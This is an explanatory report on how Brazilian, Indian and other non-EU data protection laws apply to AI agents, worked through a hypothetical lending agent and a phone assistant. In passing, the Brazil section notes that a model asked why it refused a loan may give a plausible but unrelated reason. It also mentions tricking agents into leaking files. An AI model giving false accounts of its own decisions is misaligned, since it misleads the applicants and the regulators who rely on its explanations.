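# How data protection laws outside the EU and US constrain autonomous AI agents

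## What agents do with personal data, and how data protection law works

Data protection law governs how companies and public bodies collect, use, share and keep information about people. Most countries now have a general data protection statute, and usually a regulator that enforces it. These countries include Brazil, India, China, South Korea, Japan, Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa. Legislators wrote most of these statutes with databases, websites and marketing lists in mind.

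An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks using outside software, with limited human direction. Agents read mailboxes, files and databases, combine what they find, and act on it. Data protection law applies wherever this material concerns identifiable people, whether or not the statute mentions AI. How well the rules fit software that chooses its own steps is harder to determine and depends on how agents work.

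### How an agent works

A chatbot uses a language model, a program that produces text by prediction, to answer what a person types, and the person decides what to do with the answer. An agent runs the same sort of model in a loop. A person sets a goal, the model proposes a step, and ordinary software carries out the step and returns the result to the model, which then proposes another. The loop ends when the agent reaches the goal or hits a limit.

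Most steps involve a tool call, a request that the agent sends to outside software such as a search engine, a database or another company's service. The agent also needs permissions, such as a password to the mailbox or an account with the payment service. Some agents control the cursor and read the screen, so they can reach everything the user can. Many also have agent memory, information that the agent stores and reuses in later tasks. A language model has no such memory by itself, so designers add it. In *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), Spain's regulator, the AEPD, describes several kinds of long-term memory, including a continuously updated profile of the user. It also counts the system's activity logs as a "shadow memory".

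*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes autonomy over goals from autonomy over means. Only the user chooses the goal, but the agent chooses the means and may change them as information comes in. In older automation, a programmer writes out every step, so a lawyer can check the list beforehand. With an agent, no complete list exists until the run is over, and the next run may differ. The AEPD warns that even a small variation, such as a delay in one service's reply, can lead an agent to take different steps.

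In a small experiment in 2025, the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine, with instructions to stock it, set prices and make a profit. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) recounts that Claude found suppliers for the speciality drinks staff wanted, sold novelty metal cubes below cost, and at one point proposed to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and red tie. Nobody at the company had planned for that proposal. Agents have become far more capable since, but a more capable agent also has more ways to carry out its instructions.

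### Two examples

Take an invented lender that receives 10,000 loan applications a month and hands them to an agent. For each applicant the agent carries out what may be called the lending task:

1. It reads the loan application, with the applicant's name, address, employer and income.
2. It reads the bank feed that the applicant linked to prove that income.
3. It searches the web and public registers for the applicant.
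4. It sends a summary to a fraud-scoring tool that another company runs abroad.
5. It stores a profile of the applicant in its memory.
6. It grants or refuses the loan. A clerk approves the refusals in batches, 200 of them in 30 minutes, or nine seconds each.
7. Later it uses the profile to offer the applicant insurance.

The agent takes in personal data in the first three steps, and more of it than the loan requires. A bank feed that proves a salary also shows payments to a clinic, a trade union or a church. The agent openly sends data out at step 4, but some data leaves earlier. The AEPD regards tool calls as partial outputs to the outside world, which the organisation may never notice. The web search in step 3, for example, gives a search company the applicant's name. If the model runs on another firm's servers, every step may send data to that firm.

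In between, the agent combines data. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) lists seven states of information (collected, retrieved, transformed, inferred, generated, remembered, acted upon) and observes that classical data governance dealt with collected information. The profile in step 5 consists mostly of information in the later states. For example, it may record that the applicant is probably getting divorced, although no form asked about this and no register contains it.

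The second example, the assistant task, involves a personal agent on someone's phone. The agent reads messages, including those other people wrote, and books and pays on the owner's behalf. Suppose the owner asks it to arrange dinner with a friend who once mentioned in a message that they have coeliac disease. The agent finds the message, passes the diagnosis to a restaurant's booking service and pays the deposit. The friend has never dealt with the agent, its supplier or the restaurant.

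### Who answers for the agent

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Many countries have borrowed from the GDPR since the EU adopted it in 2016. Many of them also borrowed Article 22, which restricts decisions that software makes about a person without meaningful human involvement. Others did not. Some of their laws are older than the GDPR, some are structured differently, and several give people no rights over automated decisions.

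The definition of personal data includes an agent's inferences about people. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), warns in *Data protection and privacy risks* (2026) that agents can infer and create new personal information rapidly and at scale.

Most duties fall on the controller, the party that decides why and how to use personal data. The controller is called a data fiduciary in India's statute, a personal information handler in China's, a data user in Hong Kong's and a responsible party in South Africa's. A processor handles personal data on the controller's behalf, and the data subject is the person the data is about. An agent is not a legal person, so it can be neither controller nor processor. The ICO expects some organisations to try to blame their agents for errors, but holds that the organisation remains responsible.

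That conclusion needs an argument, because an agent determines much about how a task uses data. Reed and colleagues argue that a company makes a decision about purposes and means when it deploys an agent able to choose its own means, and that the agent's acts fall within that decision. Regulators reasoned similarly about older systems. The Dutch tax authority's scoring software marked thousands of benefit applicants from minorities as suspected fraudsters. The authority argued that no human had personally decided to discriminate, but the Dutch regulator rejected that argument. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), the regulator also warned in February 2026 that organisations remain fully accountable for highly autonomous agents with broad access to their systems.

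Reed and colleagues think the duty is in practice closer to due diligence than to an absolute obligation, partly because regulators tend to be more lenient with firms that followed their guidance, and partly because no system of governance can prevent every failure. It can also be unclear which organisation is the controller. In November 2026 the law firm Bristows asked whether it is the developer who designed the agent or the party that set it the task, and suggested that treating them as joint controllers, who share responsibility, might avoid having to choose. The question matters a lot for the assistant on a phone but hardly at all for the lender, which chose the business, the agent and the data.

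Each outside service also needs a legal role. On the AEPD's analysis, a service that receives personal data to do a job for the controller is a processor, while a body that supplies or receives data for its own purposes is a second controller. A public register that answers the lender's query is therefore a controller. The fraud-scoring company is a processor if it only returns a score, but a controller if it also keeps the summaries to improve its own product. The lender can find out which by reading the contract. When an agent picks a scoring tool from a catalogue in the middle of a run, it also determines the legal relationship, possibly without anyone having read the contract.

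### Purposes, legal bases and the amount of data

Under the GDPR, a controller needs a legal basis before it uses personal data. The six bases are consent, a contract with the data subject, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, and a legitimate interest that the data subject's own interests do not override. National lists differ, some of them sharply. Under purpose limitation, a controller that collects data for one stated purpose also needs a fresh justification to use it for an unrelated one.

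In the lending task, reading the application is easy to justify, since the applicant asked for a loan. The insurance offer at step 7 is harder to justify. The GDPR's test for a new use covers the link between the two purposes, the setting in which the controller collected the data, how sensitive the data is, the consequences for the person, and safeguards such as encryption. The offer does badly on most of these factors because it uses a bank feed that the applicant linked to prove income, so the lender would probably have to ask for consent first.

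Agents also make it harder to tell people in advance how their data will be used. When a controller collects data from people, it must tell them the purpose, the legal basis and at least the categories of recipient, but the agent chooses its sources and tools afterwards. Bristows writes that data protection law "demands that you think in advance", and a controller that leaves the details to an agent cannot fully do so. *When 'agentic AI' meets data protection law* (Fenwick, Jurcys and Minssen, 2026) goes further and calls consent and purpose limitation "functionally obsolete" where nobody can determine an agent's intent beforehand.

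That seems too strong, at least for the lender. A purpose is not a method. Deciding whether to lend this person money is a specific purpose whichever registers the agent consults, and the lender fixed it. The AEPD argues along these lines with an employee's business trip: the analysis of purpose and lawfulness is the same whether an office assistant, a travel agency or an agent makes the bookings. What the lender cannot write down beforehand is the exact list of data and recipients, and that is where most of the trouble lies. (The stronger claim has more force for a personal assistant, whose owner may want something different every hour.)

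The ICO warns organisations against getting round this difficulty by stating a purpose so broad that it covers anything the agent might do. It also tells them not to give agents access to information "just because it might be useful in the future". This applies data minimisation, the rule that a controller may collect and use only the data needed for its purpose. Many of the people the ICO consulted wanted the organisation or user to choose at the outset which information and systems an agent may access for a given purpose. Others preferred wider access from the start, because agents perform better with more context.

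The AEPD gives the example of an agent that needs to find out whether an employee is on the guest list for an event. The agent could download the whole list, including everyone else's details, or ask the organiser whether that employee is on it. Step 2 of the lending task resembles the download, because the agent needs a few months of salary payments and gets the entire account.

Surplus data can do harm. The GDPR, and many laws like it, give extra protection to data on health, religion, ethnic origin, union membership and similar matters. The ICO points out that an agent may infer such facts and make decisions based on them, even where its stated purpose has nothing to do with them. Entries for a clinic, a union or a church in a bank feed would be enough for an agent to make such inferences.

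### Access, correction and deletion

Data subjects can usually ask a controller to give them a copy of their data, correct errors and, in some circumstances, delete the data. Under the GDPR, the controller normally has a month to respond and must, where possible, pass corrections and deletions on to every recipient. To do this, the controller has to know where the data is. After one run of the lending task, the data is in the lender's files, in agent memory, in the logs, with the fraud-scoring company and perhaps with the model's supplier. The AEPD adds that when one model serves several activities, its logs contain the prompts and inferences from all of them.

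Correcting personal data is harder than providing access to it. The ICO describes a lettings company whose agent judges a prospective tenant using incorrect information from one of a vast number of data sets, and makes further inferences from it. The original error may be difficult to find, and correcting it does not correct the inferences. A language model can also invent a plausible falsehood, called a hallucination, which can affect a series of decisions once it is in the agent's memory. A false entry in the loan applicant's profile could lead to a refusal at step 6 and a worse insurance offer at step 7.

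### Decisions and impact assessments

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal effects or affect them to a similar degree. A controller may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. When it relies on a contract or consent, the controller must let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. Bristows traces the rule to a 1995 EU directive.

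Refusing a loan can plainly have an effect of that size, so a great deal hangs on the clerk at step 6. If the clerk's approval counts as human involvement, the refusal is no longer solely automated, and the right falls away under any law with the same wording. Nine seconds is enough to glance at a name and a score. It is not enough to open the bank feed. The AEPD lists four ways of dividing the work: the agent proposes and the human acts, the two collaborate, the agent acts with human approval, or the agent acts while the human watches. On paper the lender has chosen human approval. At 200 refusals in half an hour, the clerk is mostly watching. (Approved loans go out with no clerk at all, though few people contest a loan they wanted.)

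Reed and colleagues see a clear risk that human reviewers will at some point start to rubber-stamp what the software suggests. Regulators share this worry, and in September 2025 the Global Privacy Assembly, the worldwide gathering of data protection regulators, passed a *Resolution on meaningful human oversight of decisions involving AI systems*. Canada's regulator submitted it, and the co-sponsors included the regulators of Argentina and France. Each country still applies its own test of how much the human reviewer must do.

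A less obvious gap is that Article 22 concerns the decision, but an agent makes dozens of smaller choices before reaching it. These include how many registers to search, whether a court judgment belongs to the applicant or to someone with the same name, and which facts to put in the summary. None of these choices has a legal effect by itself, but together they may largely determine the result. A clerk who sees only the recommendation doesn't review any of them.

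Risky uses of data also call for an impact assessment, in which the controller studies and documents the risks to people beforehand. The GDPR requires one for systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to significant decisions about them. The ICO explains in *What else do we need to consider if Article 22 applies?* that this duty holds even where a human takes part, so a lender whose clerk helps make the decisions must still do the assessment. In the AEPD's view, whether an agent triggers the duty depends on the activity and the type of agent. Deciding what to assess is difficult. If an agent can take different steps on different days for the same loan application, tests before launch will capture only some of what it later does.

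### Borders and households

Many laws restrict transfers of personal data abroad so that the data does not lose its protection on arrival. They usually allow a transfer if officials have found that the destination protects data well enough, if contract terms bind the recipient, or if the data subject consents. Step 4 of the lending task is such a transfer. A lender that uses one foreign fraud-scoring company can arrange the safeguards once, but an agent that can choose among tools may send data to a new country halfway through a run. Where the required guarantees are missing, the AEPD tells controllers to consider redesigning the agent or choosing a different one.

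Many of the laws also apply to companies abroad, on terms similar to the GDPR's. The GDPR covers a firm with no office in the EU if it offers goods or services to people there or monitors their behaviour there. A developer in California whose agent serves borrowers in São Paulo or Seoul may therefore also be subject to Brazilian or South Korean law.

Most of these laws exempt what individuals do with data for purely personal or household purposes. Without this exemption, people would need a legal basis to keep an address book. In the assistant task, the exemption may well cover the phone's owner. It is much less likely to cover the company that supplies the agent, because that company's business involves handling the messages of its customers and of everyone who writes to them. Such an assistant needs access to a lot of information to be useful, and the ICO sees a growing risk of surveillance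 and data breaches in that accumulation.

On 4 December 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises many of the large technology companies under the GDPR, warned in its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026) that people who write to somebody with such an agent, as the friend did, are likely to know nothing about it. Several companies had planned to train AI models on private messages extracted by their agents or similar tools, but committed not to after talks with the Commission. Those commitments cover training, and do not stop the agent from reading the friend's message about the diagnosis and passing it to the restaurant.

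## Brazil: a right to have automated decisions reviewed

Brazil's general data protection law, the *Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados Pessoais (LGPD)* (2018), resembles the GDPR in most respects. It has the same roles of controller and processor, similar principles and a similar definition of personal data, and it covers foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in Brazil or collect data there. But the GDPR limits in advance which decisions software may make alone, while in Brazil a lender, for example, may let an agent decide every application, and the applicant can ask for a review afterwards.

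Since 2019 the statute has not required the reviewer to be human, so a lender might use a second agent to review the first one's decisions. Brazil's regulator, the Agência Nacional de Proteção de Dados (ANPD), has not yet ruled on whether that is lawful, and its draft plans for 2027 and 2028 include no date for a final rule.

### Purposes and legal bases

Three principles in Article 6 limit what personal data an agent may collect and how it may use it. The purpose principle requires the controller to have specific and legitimate purposes, tell the person what they are, and not later use the data in a way incompatible with them. Adequacy requires the use to fit what the controller told the person, given the context. Necessity is the LGPD's version of data minimisation. An agent that downloads three years of bank transactions to check three months of salary probably complies with the first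 two principles and breaches the third.

Article 7 lists ten legal bases, compared with the GDPR's six. The additions are research, legal proceedings, health care and credit protection. A lender can read the loan application under the contract basis, which covers preliminary steps that the applicant requests, and can try to justify much of the remaining processing as credit protection. It is unclear how far that basis extends, because the statute gives it a single line and a reference to other legislation. In a technical note on its plans, the ANPD (2026) listed guidance on credit protection as the only one of 19 current projects that it had not started. The guidance is supposed to cover scraping data from websites, so lenders still lack guidance on the web search in step 3 of the lending task.

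Article 10 sets specific conditions for relying on legitimate interest. The controller must point to a concrete situation, respect the person's legitimate expectations, use only strictly necessary data and be open about its processing. The ANPD may demand an impact assessment. An instruction to "find out whatever you can about this applicant" would be hard to defend under these conditions. Controllers and processors must also keep records of their operations, especially when they rely on legitimate interest, so a lender has a legal reason to keep its agent's logs.

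Consent must refer to specific purposes, and the LGPD makes general authorisations void. This is awkward for personal assistants, whose owners often grant one broad permission at installation. If the purpose changes and no longer fits the original consent, the controller must tell the person beforehand, and the person may withdraw consent. So if a loan applicant shares a bank feed to prove income, the lender can't rely on that consent to reuse the feed to sell insurance.

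The rules on sensitive data may cause an agent's operator the most trouble. Article 11 allows fewer legal bases than the rules for ordinary data, and omits legitimate interest and credit protection. It also applies to any use of data that reveals sensitive facts and may harm the person. If an agent notices regular payments to a kidney clinic and marks the applicant down, the lender needs specific, separately highlighted consent or one of a few exceptions, even though it never asked about health. The exception for preventing fraud covers identifying and authenticating people when they register on electronic systems, which is much narrower than fraud scoring.

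### Public data

Agents search the web by default, and the LGPD protects personal data they find there even if it is public. Anyone who uses publicly accessible data must consider the purpose, good faith and public interest that justified making it available. A controller doesn't need consent to use data that people have plainly made public about themselves, but their rights and the law's general principles still apply. A controller may use either kind of data for a new purpose if that purpose is legitimate and specific and the person's rights are preserved.

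The lender therefore needs to analyze a register of court judgments separately from an applicant's holiday photographs. Courts publish judgments partly so that people can check on those they deal with, and a lender uses them for a similar purpose. The applicant posted the photographs for friends. The lender might not need consent to use them, but it would still have to explain why they are relevant to a loan. An agent that copies information from both sources into one summary, without noting where each fact came from, makes that much harder to explain.

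### What Article 20 covers

Article 20 gives people the right to request a review of decisions based solely on automated processing of personal data that affect their interests. The right expressly covers decisions that define a person's personal, professional, consumer or credit profile, or aspects of their personality.

This is broader than the GDPR's rule in two ways. First, "affect their interests" is a lower threshold than a legal or similarly significant effect. Someone who gets the loan at a worse interest rate can presumably ask for a review too, and in the lending task no clerk looks at approvals. Second, the Brazilian rule refers to profiles, so the profile that the agent stores at step 5 is arguably open to review before anyone uses it to refuse anything. The GDPR's rule may miss an agent's intermediate choices.

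Article 20 is weaker than the GDPR's Article 22 in another way, because it prohibits nothing. The controller needs no special ground for leaving a decision to software and need not offer a human contact. Maranhão and a co-author also stress that Brazil's rules are distinct because the legislature chose a right to review. European case law on Article 22 is therefore an unreliable guide to Article 20.

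The controller must also, on request, give clear and adequate information about the criteria and procedures behind the decision. For an older scoring system, that might mean a list of variables and a cut-off. An agent has instructions, tools, a record of the sources it consulted on that run, and a model whose inner workings can't be reduced to a list. The ANPD acknowledges that even developers may not know why an opaque model produced a particular result. But because the duty also covers procedures, the lender can at least disclose which registers the agent searched, what it found, what it sent to the fraud-scoring company and what score came back. Asking the model afterwards why it refused the loan is a poor substitute, since it may give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the refusal.

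The duty to explain is subject to commercial and industrial secrecy. If a controller refuses to give an applicant information on that ground, the ANPD may audit the system for discrimination. The ANPD also has a general power to audit controllers during inspections, whether or not they claim secrecy. Auditing an agent would be laborious, because the agent may take different steps on each run. An auditor who submitted pairs of applications that differed only in, say, the applicant's neighbourhood would have to run each pair many times.

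### How the human reviewer disappeared

The 2018 statute originally guaranteed review by a natural person. A provisional measure of December 2018 removed the requirement that the reviewer be a natural person, as Nazareno and Pinheiro record in a paper for the Chamber of Deputies. A provisional measure is a presidential decree that takes effect at once but needs Congress to convert it into law. When Congress converted this one in 2019, it tried to restore the requirement with a new paragraph, under which the ANPD would write rules for human review that took account of the organisation's nature and size or how much data it handled.

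President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed that paragraph on 8 July 2019. In his veto message, *Mensagem nº 288, de 8 de julho de 2019*, he argued that requiring human review of every automated decision would make many companies' business models unworkable, particularly those of start-ups, and would interfere with credit risk analysis. He said this would reduce credit and raise prices, affecting inflation and even monetary policy. The central bank was among the bodies that asked for the veto.

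The message contains no figures, and the argument looks overstated, because only people who ask get a review. Suppose the lender refuses 4,000 of its 10,000 monthly applicants, and 5% of those refused ask for a review. At 15 minutes each, those 200 reviews take 50 hours, or about a third of one employee's month. The vetoed paragraph also let the ANPD consider a company's size and the volume of its data processing, so it might have been able to set lighter requirements for start-ups. The objection is stronger for a platform that makes millions of small decisions a day, many of which could "affect interests" in Article 20's loose sense.

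Congress let the veto stand. The state-owned IT company Serpro wrote in *Congresso aprecia veto ao artigo 20 da LGPD* that another machine could now carry out the review.

### May one agent review another?

The legislative history is the best argument for Serpro's reading. The statute originally included the words "natural person". One president removed them, Congress tried to restore them, and a second president blocked the attempt. Congress eventually accepted this. A court that interpreted Article 20 to require a human reviewer would be restoring a requirement that the lawmaking process removed.

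If the point of a review is to find mistakes, a second agent may well find more of them than a human would. It can read the whole bank feed, check every register and compare the case with a thousand others, while the clerk in the lending task has nine seconds. Human reviewers are also expensive, and Sardinha accepts that requiring them could discourage digital businesses to some extent.

On the other side, Article 20 still promises a review, even if it no longer requires a human reviewer, and running the same model again on the same summary hardly counts as one. If the first agent confused the applicant with someone of the same name, the second would probably repeat the mistake. Sardinha's main worry is similarly that, without a human reviewer, unfair and discriminatory decisions may perpetuate themselves. Other parts of the LGPD support this objection by requiring controllers to keep data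 accurate, avoid unlawful discrimination and be able to demonstrate that their safeguards work. A lender whose reviewing agent has upheld all 2,000 refusals it reviewed would struggle to show that its reviews are an effective safeguard.

Read literally, Article 20 also lets the applicant keep requesting reviews until a person conducts one. If software alone conducts a review, the result is itself a decision based solely on automated processing that affects the applicant's interests, so it too can be reviewed. A lender would answer that the right is to one review, and a court would probably agree, but the statute does not limit the number.

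Courts may settle some of this before the regulator does. *A visão dos tribunais sobre a revisão das decisões automatizadas*, by Silva and Silva, examines how courts read Article 20 now that it does not specify who must carry out the review. The ANPD's planning documents also refer to higher-court rulings on automated decisions by ride-hailing apps.

An agent can probably review another agent's decision if the review is real. At a minimum, the reviewing agent should check the original sources, consider anything the applicant has added, and have the power to reverse the result. Using a different model would help, since two copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. This reading is an inference from the statute's general principles, and the ANPD could still require a human reviewer in some cases.

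It is also uncertain whether the ANPD has the power to do so. The vetoed paragraph would have explicitly given it that task. Without that paragraph, the ANPD would have to rely on its general powers to make rules on data protection and to interpret the statute. A company could argue that a regulator may not reintroduce by rule what the president vetoed and Congress declined to restore, and that the LGPD requires the ANPD to intervene as little as possible when it imposes conditions on private firms.

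### A refused applicant asks for a review

Suppose the lender's agent found a court judgment for unpaid debts against someone with the applicant's name. It put the judgment in its summary, the fraud-scoring tool abroad returned a bad score, and the agent recommended refusal. The clerk approved the recommendation along with 199 others.

The lender's first defence will be that a clerk approved the refusal, since Article 20 covers only decisions based *solely* on automated processing. The LGPD has no test for how much the clerk must do. The UK has gone further in developing one. A nine-second approval without access to the evidence looks like a formality, and a court or the ANPD could well treat the refusal as automated. But the applicant may have to argue this, and will not know how long the clerk took unless somebody discloses it.

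While that argument continues, the applicant has other rights that don't depend on it:

1. The applicant requests access to the data. The lender has 15 days to provide a full statement, including where the data came from, the criteria it used and the purpose. The judgment should show up here, if the agent recorded its source.
2. The applicant asks for a correction. The lender must correct its own records, including the profile in agent memory, and immediately tell those with whom it shared the data to do the same, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.
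3. The applicant asks for a review under Article 20 and for the criteria and procedures behind the refusal.

If the reviewing agent receives only the first agent's summary, which describes a debtor with a bad score, it will uphold the refusal. If it checks the court register again and compares taxpayer numbers, it will find that the applicant and the debtor are different people. It should then request a new fraud score, because the old one was based on the other person's court judgment, and decide the application again. The lender should keep a record of these steps, since it may have to prove that the review was effective.

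Article 20 itself sets no deadline for the review. An applicant who is dissatisfied with the outcome or gets no response can petition the ANPD after complaining to the lender, go to a consumer protection body, or sue. In court, the LGPD allows the judge to reverse the burden of proof if the claim is plausible, the applicant lacks the means to produce evidence, or producing it would be excessively burdensome. This could matter a great deal with agents, because the lender holds the logs and the applicant has only a refusal email.

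### The slow progress of the rules

The ANPD opened a project on AI in May 2024, with the interpretation of Article 20 as a central task, and called for public comments that November. *Balanço da Agenda Regulatória 2025–2026* (Machado and Vieira, 2026) reports that the agency's technical staff were still drafting as of 30 June 2026. The agency has since decided to split the work into one project on generative AI and another on the review of automated decisions.

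The draft of the ANPD's *Agenda Regulatória 2027-2028* gives the following targets for the projects that matter most to the lender:

| Project | Next step | Final approval |
|---|---|---|
| Data subjects' rights, including procedures under Article 20 | Final approval | First half of 2027 |
| Impact assessments | Consultation, first half of 2027 | Second half of 2027 |
| Generative AI | Impact analysis, second half of 2027 | Second half of 2028 |
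| Credit protection | Impact analysis, second half of 2027 | Second half of 2028 |
| Review of automated decisions | Impact analysis, first half of 2028 | No date |

The last project would settle whether the reviewer must be human. Its description includes criteria for "possible" human intervention, so the ANPD evidently regards the question as open. The consultation on that project would come in the second half of 2028, ten years after Brazil passed the statute. The rule on data subjects' rights should arrive sooner and may at least set deadlines and procedures for requests. These dates could change, since the agenda is a draft on which the ANPD (2026) took comments until 16 October. They may also slip, since the ANPD had finished one of its 19 projects for 2025 and 2026 when it proposed the new agenda.

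The obvious cause of the delay is that Brazil has given the ANPD responsibility for children's safety online and for new duties on internet platforms. Nine of the 17 projects in the draft agenda concern those subjects. The ANPD appears to have issued no guidance on agents specifically, but it has published a study of generative AI, released in English in July (ANPD, 2026). AI is also among its enforcement priorities for 2026 and 2027, according to the CADE Project, which reports on digital policy.

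### The sandbox and the AI bill

The ANPD's most direct work on agents is in its regulatory sandbox, where selected companies test products under its supervision. The law firm TozziniFreire describes the sandbox in *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026). One of the three participants, Metatext, makes a platform for securing autonomous agents. The other two work on railway management and medical AI.

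The first cycle began on 18 March 2026, and the ANPD published a report on it on 2 July. According to TozziniFreire, the cycle mostly involved setting up the test environments and identifying technological, legal and operational obstacles. The report found that the companies and the University of São Paulo's AI centre needed to communicate better. It also described emerging practices: Metatext uses synthetic data to reduce risk, the railway company replaces identifying details in secure environments, and the medical company uses an evaluation tool with health professionals.

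Synthetic data is a sensible way to test whether somebody can trick an agent into leaking a file. It will not help much with Article 20, because no real person is refused a loan or disputes the reasons. The sandbox runs until December 2026, and its later cycles, on security, transparency and data governance, may be more informative.

Brazil's proposed AI law, Bill 2338/2023, could change the legal position sooner than the ANPD's own rules. The Senate approved the bill on 10 December 2024. Its version would partly undo the 2019 veto by giving people a right to human review of decisions by high-risk AI systems. The Chamber of Deputies has not voted on it. The Chamber's president and the bill's rapporteur agreed on a vote for 27 May 2026, but TozziniFreire reports that political deadlock, disputed provisions and the election calendar delayed it. In August there was still no new date. In December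 2025 the government sent Congress a second bill, under which the ANPD would coordinate AI regulation nationally.

### Enforcement

The ANPD can fine a company up to 2% of its group's revenue in Brazil for the previous year, capped at R$50 million per infraction. It can also order the company to delete data, suspend a database for six months (renewable once), or partly or completely ban the company from handling personal data. Suspensions and bans require an earlier sanction in the same case. Bolsonaro vetoed the suspension and ban powers in 2019, arguing that they could disrupt banks and public services. Congress overrode that veto but let his veto of the human review requirement stand.

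In its best-known AI case, the ANPD ordered Meta on 2 July 2024 to stop using Brazilians' posts to train generative AI, with a penalty of R$50,000 for each day it failed to comply. The regulator doubted that Meta could rely on legitimate interest, and objected to unclear notices, obstacles to opting out and the use of children's data. It lifted the suspension on 30 August, without fining Meta, after the company agreed to notify users, simplify the opt-out and leave out under-18s for the time being. Training went ahead under those conditions. The order had taken effect immediately, which matters with software that can process thousands of people's data in a day.

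Fines take longer. On 25 August 2026 the ANPD (2026) announced a fine of R$153.7 million against ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, over children's data, after setting out its investigation's findings in 2024. The fine appears to be the agency's largest. It exceeds the R$50 million ceiling because that ceiling applies to each infraction and the ANPD found five, making the maximum R$250 million. The agency also ordered ByteDance to delete the data. ByteDance separately committed to a compliance plan and had ten working days to appeal against the fine to the ANPD's board.

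The ANPD counted infractions by type of failure, not by the number of children affected. It found two in the version of TikTok that needs no account, two in the version with an account, and one across both. If it treated the lender similarly, an agent's mishandling of 10,000 applications in the same way would count as one infraction, or a few. A lender with R$1 billion in Brazilian revenue could be fined up to R$20 million for each. The fifth infraction was a failure to demonstrate effective measures for complying with the law. A lender that cannot reconstruct what its agent did would be exposed to the same finding, even if most of the loan decisions were right.

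A provisional measure of September 2025, which became Law 15.352 in February 2026, made the ANPD more independent by turning it into a regulatory agency with administrative and financial autonomy, the same status as Brazil's telecoms and energy regulators. The agency is still developing its technical capacity. Lobato (2026) reported in September 2026, in *ANPD terá centro de IA e reforça estrutura para fiscalizar novas tecnologias*, that it was building an internal AI centre to train specialists and analyse systems itself. According to Queiroz (2026), in *ANPD paga R$ 82,8 mil por consultoria para estudos*, it has also transferred R$5.44 million to the UN Development Programme for studies related to its duties, including five individual consultancies at about R$82,800 each on AI and other subjects. Auditing a lender's agent for discrimination under Article 20 would require that sort of expertise,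 access to the logs and enough time to run the tests.

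## India: consent for a stated purpose

India's data protection law leaves most companies with little besides consent as a legal basis for using personal data, whereas Brazil's lists ten bases. *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* requires a company to state its purpose and get the person's consent to it, unless the use appears on a short list in section 7. That list includes neither performing a contract nor a general legitimate interest. The Act also gives people no right to refuse an automated decision or have one reviewed.

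Latham & Watkins' *India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 vs. the GDPR* (2026) describes the Act as India's first comprehensive data protection law. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (2025) supply much of the detail. Nearly all the duties under the Act and the Rules take effect on 13 May 2027, so lenders are still preparing to comply.

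The Act covers digital data, including digitised paper records. It applies to foreign companies that handle data in connection with offering goods or services to people in India. The GDPR also covers foreign companies that only monitor people in the EU, but the Act has no equivalent rule for India. It has no special category for sensitive data, so a record of a payment to a clinic gets the same protection as a record of a payment to a grocer.

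### What the notice must say about the bank feed

Section 6 requires consent to be free, specific, informed, unconditional and unambiguous, and the person must give it by a clear affirmative action. Consent covers only the purpose stated in the controller's notice (the "specified purpose") and the data necessary for that purpose. In one of the Act's illustrations, a telemedicine app asks for consent to provide its service and to read the user's contact list. The user agrees to both, but the consent doesn't extend to the contacts because the app doesn't need them to provide the service.

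Under Rule 3, the notice must make sense on its own, without the terms of service. It must itemise the data, state the purpose and specifically describe the goods, services or uses the data will make possible. It must also explain how to withdraw consent, exercise other rights and complain to the new regulator, the Data Protection Board of India. People can read it in English or any of the 22 languages in the Constitution's Eighth Schedule.

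For the bank feed in step 2 of the lending task, a suitable notice might read:

> To decide on your application for a personal loan of ₹300,000, we will collect from your bank the date, amount and sender of each salary payment you received in the last six months. We will use these details only to check your income. You can withdraw your consent here, ask to see or correct your data here, and complain to the Data Protection Board here.

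"Financial information" would be too vague a description of the data. The lender could instead itemise every transaction of the past three years, but the consent would still cover only the data needed to check income. If the lender also wants to see rent and loan repayments, it should state that it is checking whether the applicant can afford the loan. That is a sensible purpose for a lender, but it would hardly require seeing the clinic payments.

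The feed also names other people. A flatmate who sends half the rent each month has not consented to the lender's use of their name, and nothing in section 7 obviously covers it. A European lender could argue legitimate interest, but an Indian lender would do better to ask the bank for salary payments only. Rule 8(3) is another reason to ask for less. It requires controllers to keep the personal data they process, along with the logs, for at least a year, so the lender must store everything the agent reads.

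### Steps chosen after consent

The itemised list of data is hard to write for an agent that chooses its sources later. Suppose the lender's agent notices that the salary payments stopped in March and proposes to query a credit bureau that the notice did not mention. Under a law with a legitimate-interest basis, the lender could perhaps go ahead. In India it generally has to send a new notice and get fresh consent, or do without the query. (South Korea's regulator has argued that consent does not fit agents.)

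A vaguer notice would not solve the problem, because consent must be specific and the controller must prove both the notice and the consent if anyone disputes them. The lender could restrict the agent's tools to the sources in the notice, which is safe but loses some of the benefit of using an agent. Alternatively, the agent could pause and ask the applicant for further consent. If one in ten of the lender's 10,000 monthly applications needed a second request, the agent would pause 1,000 applications a month, and many applicants would presumably agree without reading the request.

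Section 7 only slightly eases the consent requirement for agents. Most of its nine "certain legitimate uses" concern the state, court orders, medical emergencies, epidemics and disasters. Another covers employment, including protecting the employer from loss, so a company's agent might search staff files for leaked trade secrets without asking staff for consent.

The most useful item for other businesses covers data that a person voluntarily provides for a specified purpose without objecting to its use. In the Act's illustration, someone messages an estate agent for help finding a flat, and the estate agent may use their details to look for one. A loan application is similar, so step 1 probably needs no separate consent. The item does not cover the web search in step 3, because the applicant did not provide the data the AI agent finds there.

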